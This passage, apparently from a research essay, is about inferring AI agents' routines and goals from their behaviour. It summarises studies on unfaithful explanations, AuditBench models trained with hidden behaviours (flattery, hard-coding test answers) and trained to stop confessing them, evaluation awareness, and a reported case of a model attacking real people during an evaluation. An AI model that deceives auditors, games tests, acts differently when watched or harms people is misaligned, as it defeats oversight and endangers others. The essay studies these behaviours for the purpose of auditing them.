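|---|---|---|---|---|
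| True rule | 0.356 | 0 | 1.841 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the choices | 0.392 | 0.539 | 1.946 | 0.368 |
| Simple reward-learning formula | 0.556 | 0.407 | 2.182 | 0.487 |

With four options, Llama predicted choices better than the simple formula but responded less accurately to the replaced rewards. On the grid, it did better on both measures. A model that predicts choices better can therefore also respond more accurately to replaced rewards, but researchers have to check this for each task.

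Llama could predict well without relying much on rewards because past choices contain indirect information about them. Someone who keeps choosing the same option has probably been rewarded for it. With four options, a version of Llama trained without rewards had a prediction error of 0.475, compared with 1.386 for random guessing. Replacing the rewards raised the true rule's error by 2.07 but the ordinary Llama's by only 0.19. A researcher who used Llama as a stand-in for the true rule would therefore have badly underestimated how much rewards mattered.

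Similarly, a model that predicts the coding agent's next command from the agent's earlier ones might be very accurate and still poorly predict what the agent would do if the test results lost their value.

### What choices leave open about beliefs and goals

An observer may also want to know an agent's beliefs and goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how far an agent's observed behaviour in one environment can determine what it will do in another. They assume that the agent always chooses the action it expects to work best, and that its expectations are correct in the first environment.

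Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. The disease also depends on blood pressure. Suppose hospitals now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The AI may hold either of two sets of beliefs about these patients, both of which fit everything it did and saw before. Their equations give these success rates:

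| Patients and beliefs | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either set of beliefs | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug, if the AI believes the drug favours A | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| With the second drug, if the AI believes the drug favours B | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |

The AI prescribes B to the original patients under either set of beliefs, so an observer couldn't predict what it will do for the new patients from those prescriptions, however many there were. The observations do narrow the AI's possible beliefs a little. For the new patients, it could expect B's success rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher.

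Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out an action under new conditions, especially if those conditions were already common in the original environment. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible actions further. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, observers can't rule out any action from its earlier behaviour. Observers also can't tell from behaviour alone whether the AI considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have had the same outcome.

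These results also assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. An agent may instead have learned a goal that only correlates with the intended one. For example, developers may want a coding agent to produce working software, while the agent has learned to produce software that passes the tests. The two goals lead to the same behaviour on most tasks, but not when a task is impossible and the agent can still pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The more loosely the agent's goal is tied to the intended one, the less an observer can predict from its past behaviour, and if the two goals have no known connection, the observer can predict nothing from it.

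The medical AI may also be acting from habit, in which case it won't always choose what it expects to work best. If it prescribes A to patients who take the second drug, it evidently doesn't prescribe B to everyone out of habit. If it prescribes B, it may believe B is the better choice for these patients, or it may be repeating its usual choice. A researcher could tell which by testing it on another group of patients for whom it knows B is useless.

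### Causes that an explanation leaves out

Written explanations can also omit what influenced an answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three small open models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert's influence in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

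The comparison with unaltered questions shows that the sentence influenced the answers. The source of the explanations is much less clear. A model may have invented a plausible reason for its answer without using the information about the expert, or it may have used that information without mentioning it, and the text would look the same in both cases. Likewise, saving a file may have triggered the coding agent's tests even if its explanation never mentions the save.

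Eftekharizadeh looked for the expert's influence in the models' activations while the models explained themselves. In the most promising case, a pattern in the activations tracked which option the expert had named, and editing it greatly changed what the model was likely to write next. Editing a random pattern with similar geometry had less effect. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, so that it no longer tracked the option, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the expert had named.

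Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed control like this one only that the influence is "not established". The influence might operate through another part of the network. One model passed on one measure, but the edits to the real pattern and the control differed in size, which weakens that result.

Better experiments can still rule out many alternative procedures. A researcher can give the medical AI a patient who takes the second drug, or compare near and distant numbers in a network that does modular addition. But these tests can rule out only procedures that somebody has thought of, so researchers who claim to have found a routine should list the alternatives they have ruled out.

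### Planted behaviours and AuditBench

Planted behaviours can test other detection methods as well as self-reports. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare ways of investigating a model from the outside and from the inside.

Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, hard-coding the expected test answers when a programming problem was impossible, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that showed it, and others from invented documents that described it.

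The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the investigation too easy. The researchers therefore had another model rewrite these confessions without the revealing parts. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers, and others to favour the rewritten answers over the original confessions. Both methods greatly reduced the rate of confession, the second more than the first. Models trained on documents still confessed more readily than those trained on conversations. Combining 14 behaviours with two kinds of training data and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

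Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as successful if any of the guesses was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with many automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
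| The investigator's helper writes the start of the model's replies, many times over | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools did not need access to the model's activations. They succeeded largely because a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without this help, the investigator did no better with the same methods than with ordinary chat, and it never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

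Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made results slightly worse on models given the stronger version. On the hardest group, which combined the stronger version with training on example conversations, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

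Steering towards honesty did worst because it led models to report faults they didn't have, which the investigator then investigated. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly find one in a model that had none. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than establishing which behaviour is present. The investigator sometimes had useful evidence but didn't propose the right explanation. For example, one tool showed that a model was representing the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator didn't guess that the model hard-coded the expected test answers.

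The behaviour that depended on Anthropic researchers most resembles a learned routine, because it needs a cue. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it. When the investigator had two of the models with this behaviour write the user's messages, the models wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble ordinary routines

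That method worked because the model had recently seen many similar conversations in training. A coding agent that learned, over millions of varied tasks, to run tests may have no such obvious trace. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Training a model on documents that describe a behaviour may also make it unusually easy for the model to put that behaviour into words.

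Ordinary routines may be easier to find in other ways. Developers don't normally train a coding agent to deny that it reruns tests, and its action record shows the commands. The behaviour in such a routine is often easy to identify. The hard part, which AuditBench doesn't test, is finding out what triggers the routine and whether it depends on the goal.

A more relevant test would plant two different procedures that produce the same behaviour in training. Researchers could train some copies of a coding agent to run the full test suite every time they save a file, and others to run it only when the results could have changed, using tasks on which the two rules agree. They could mix these tasks into a long course of general training to make the planted routines more like ordinary ones. An investigator who didn't know which copies had learned which rule would then have to tell them apart.

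### Models that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks somebody is testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting artificial details, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obvious to the next.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used internal readouts to look for cases where suspicion had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

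Suspicion that a model doesn't express is harder to detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance in all six open models studied. At most 6.1% of any model's responses showed even weak written signs of suspicion, and these signs had almost no correlation with the probe's reading. The probes may partly have detected differences in subject or style between the two sets of prompts, but a model's failure to mention being tested is still weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

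Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. But according to OpenAI, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Researchers therefore can't correct test results for suspicion by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI still found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models.

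Outcome devaluation is probably the behavioural indicator that becomes least reliable when a model suspects it is being evaluated. An agent that thinks an assessor will read its log may still value the test results after a prompt says that nobody will use them, which would give it a reason other than habit to run the tests. Altered puzzles are also vulnerable, because a model that suspects a trick may read the question more carefully and avoid an error it would normally make. Measures of effort become less reliable if the model spends part of its reasoning wondering about the evaluation.

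Characteristic errors probably change less when a model suspects it is being tested. A model that makes mistakes with difficult carries is unlikely to get much better at them just because it suspects a test, although it could make errors on purpose. Recurring sequences in records of ordinary work are also less affected, because nobody designed those tasks as tests.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation isn't real. In July 2026, during an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with its task. The researchers reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated.

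### A standard of evidence for one routine

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that saving a file makes the coding agent run the full test suite, whether or not the test results are useful. Like Eftekharizadeh, the researcher should decide what will count as success or failure before seeing the study's results.

If the claim is correct, the agent should run the full suite at least 85% of the time when it saves a change to a comment and nobody can use the results. It should run it no more than 15% of the time when it completes a similar step that doesn't save a file, such as writing the same comment into a chat message. Both thresholds are illustrative. The researcher then needs experiments that distinguish this routine from other procedures that could produce the same behaviour.

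| Rival explanation | Intervention | Result if saving triggers the routine | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges which tests an edit could affect | Assign comment and code edits at random | It runs the suite after nearly all of both | It runs the suite much less often after comment edits |
| The agent wants the results | Make the results useless | The rate hardly changes | The rate falls sharply |
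| The agent follows a written rule | Remove the rule | The rate hardly changes | The rate falls sharply |
| The surrounding software launches the tests | Use the same model in different software | The agent still runs the suite | The runs stop |
| Finishing any step triggers the tests | Replace the save with the chat message | The agent rarely runs the suite | It runs the suite about as often |
| The agent suspects an assessor | Compare similar edits from ordinary work | The rate is similar | The rate is much lower in ordinary work |

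A sharp fall in the rate when the results become useless would refute the claim. A rate of 90% after chat messages would also refute it, because saving would then not be the specific trigger. The claim would remain unestablished if the rate fell less sharply, for example to 60%, or if the agent misunderstood the test instructions.

The comparison with ordinary work is the hardest to arrange because the researcher has to find cases instead of creating them. One could look for projects where the test suite has reported the same failure on every run for weeks and the agent has already read a note saying so. If the agent still runs the full suite there after editing comments, it is less likely to be doing so because it suspects it is being assessed. If it skips the suite there but runs it in the experiment, the experiment has probably measured how the agent behaves when it thinks someone is watching.
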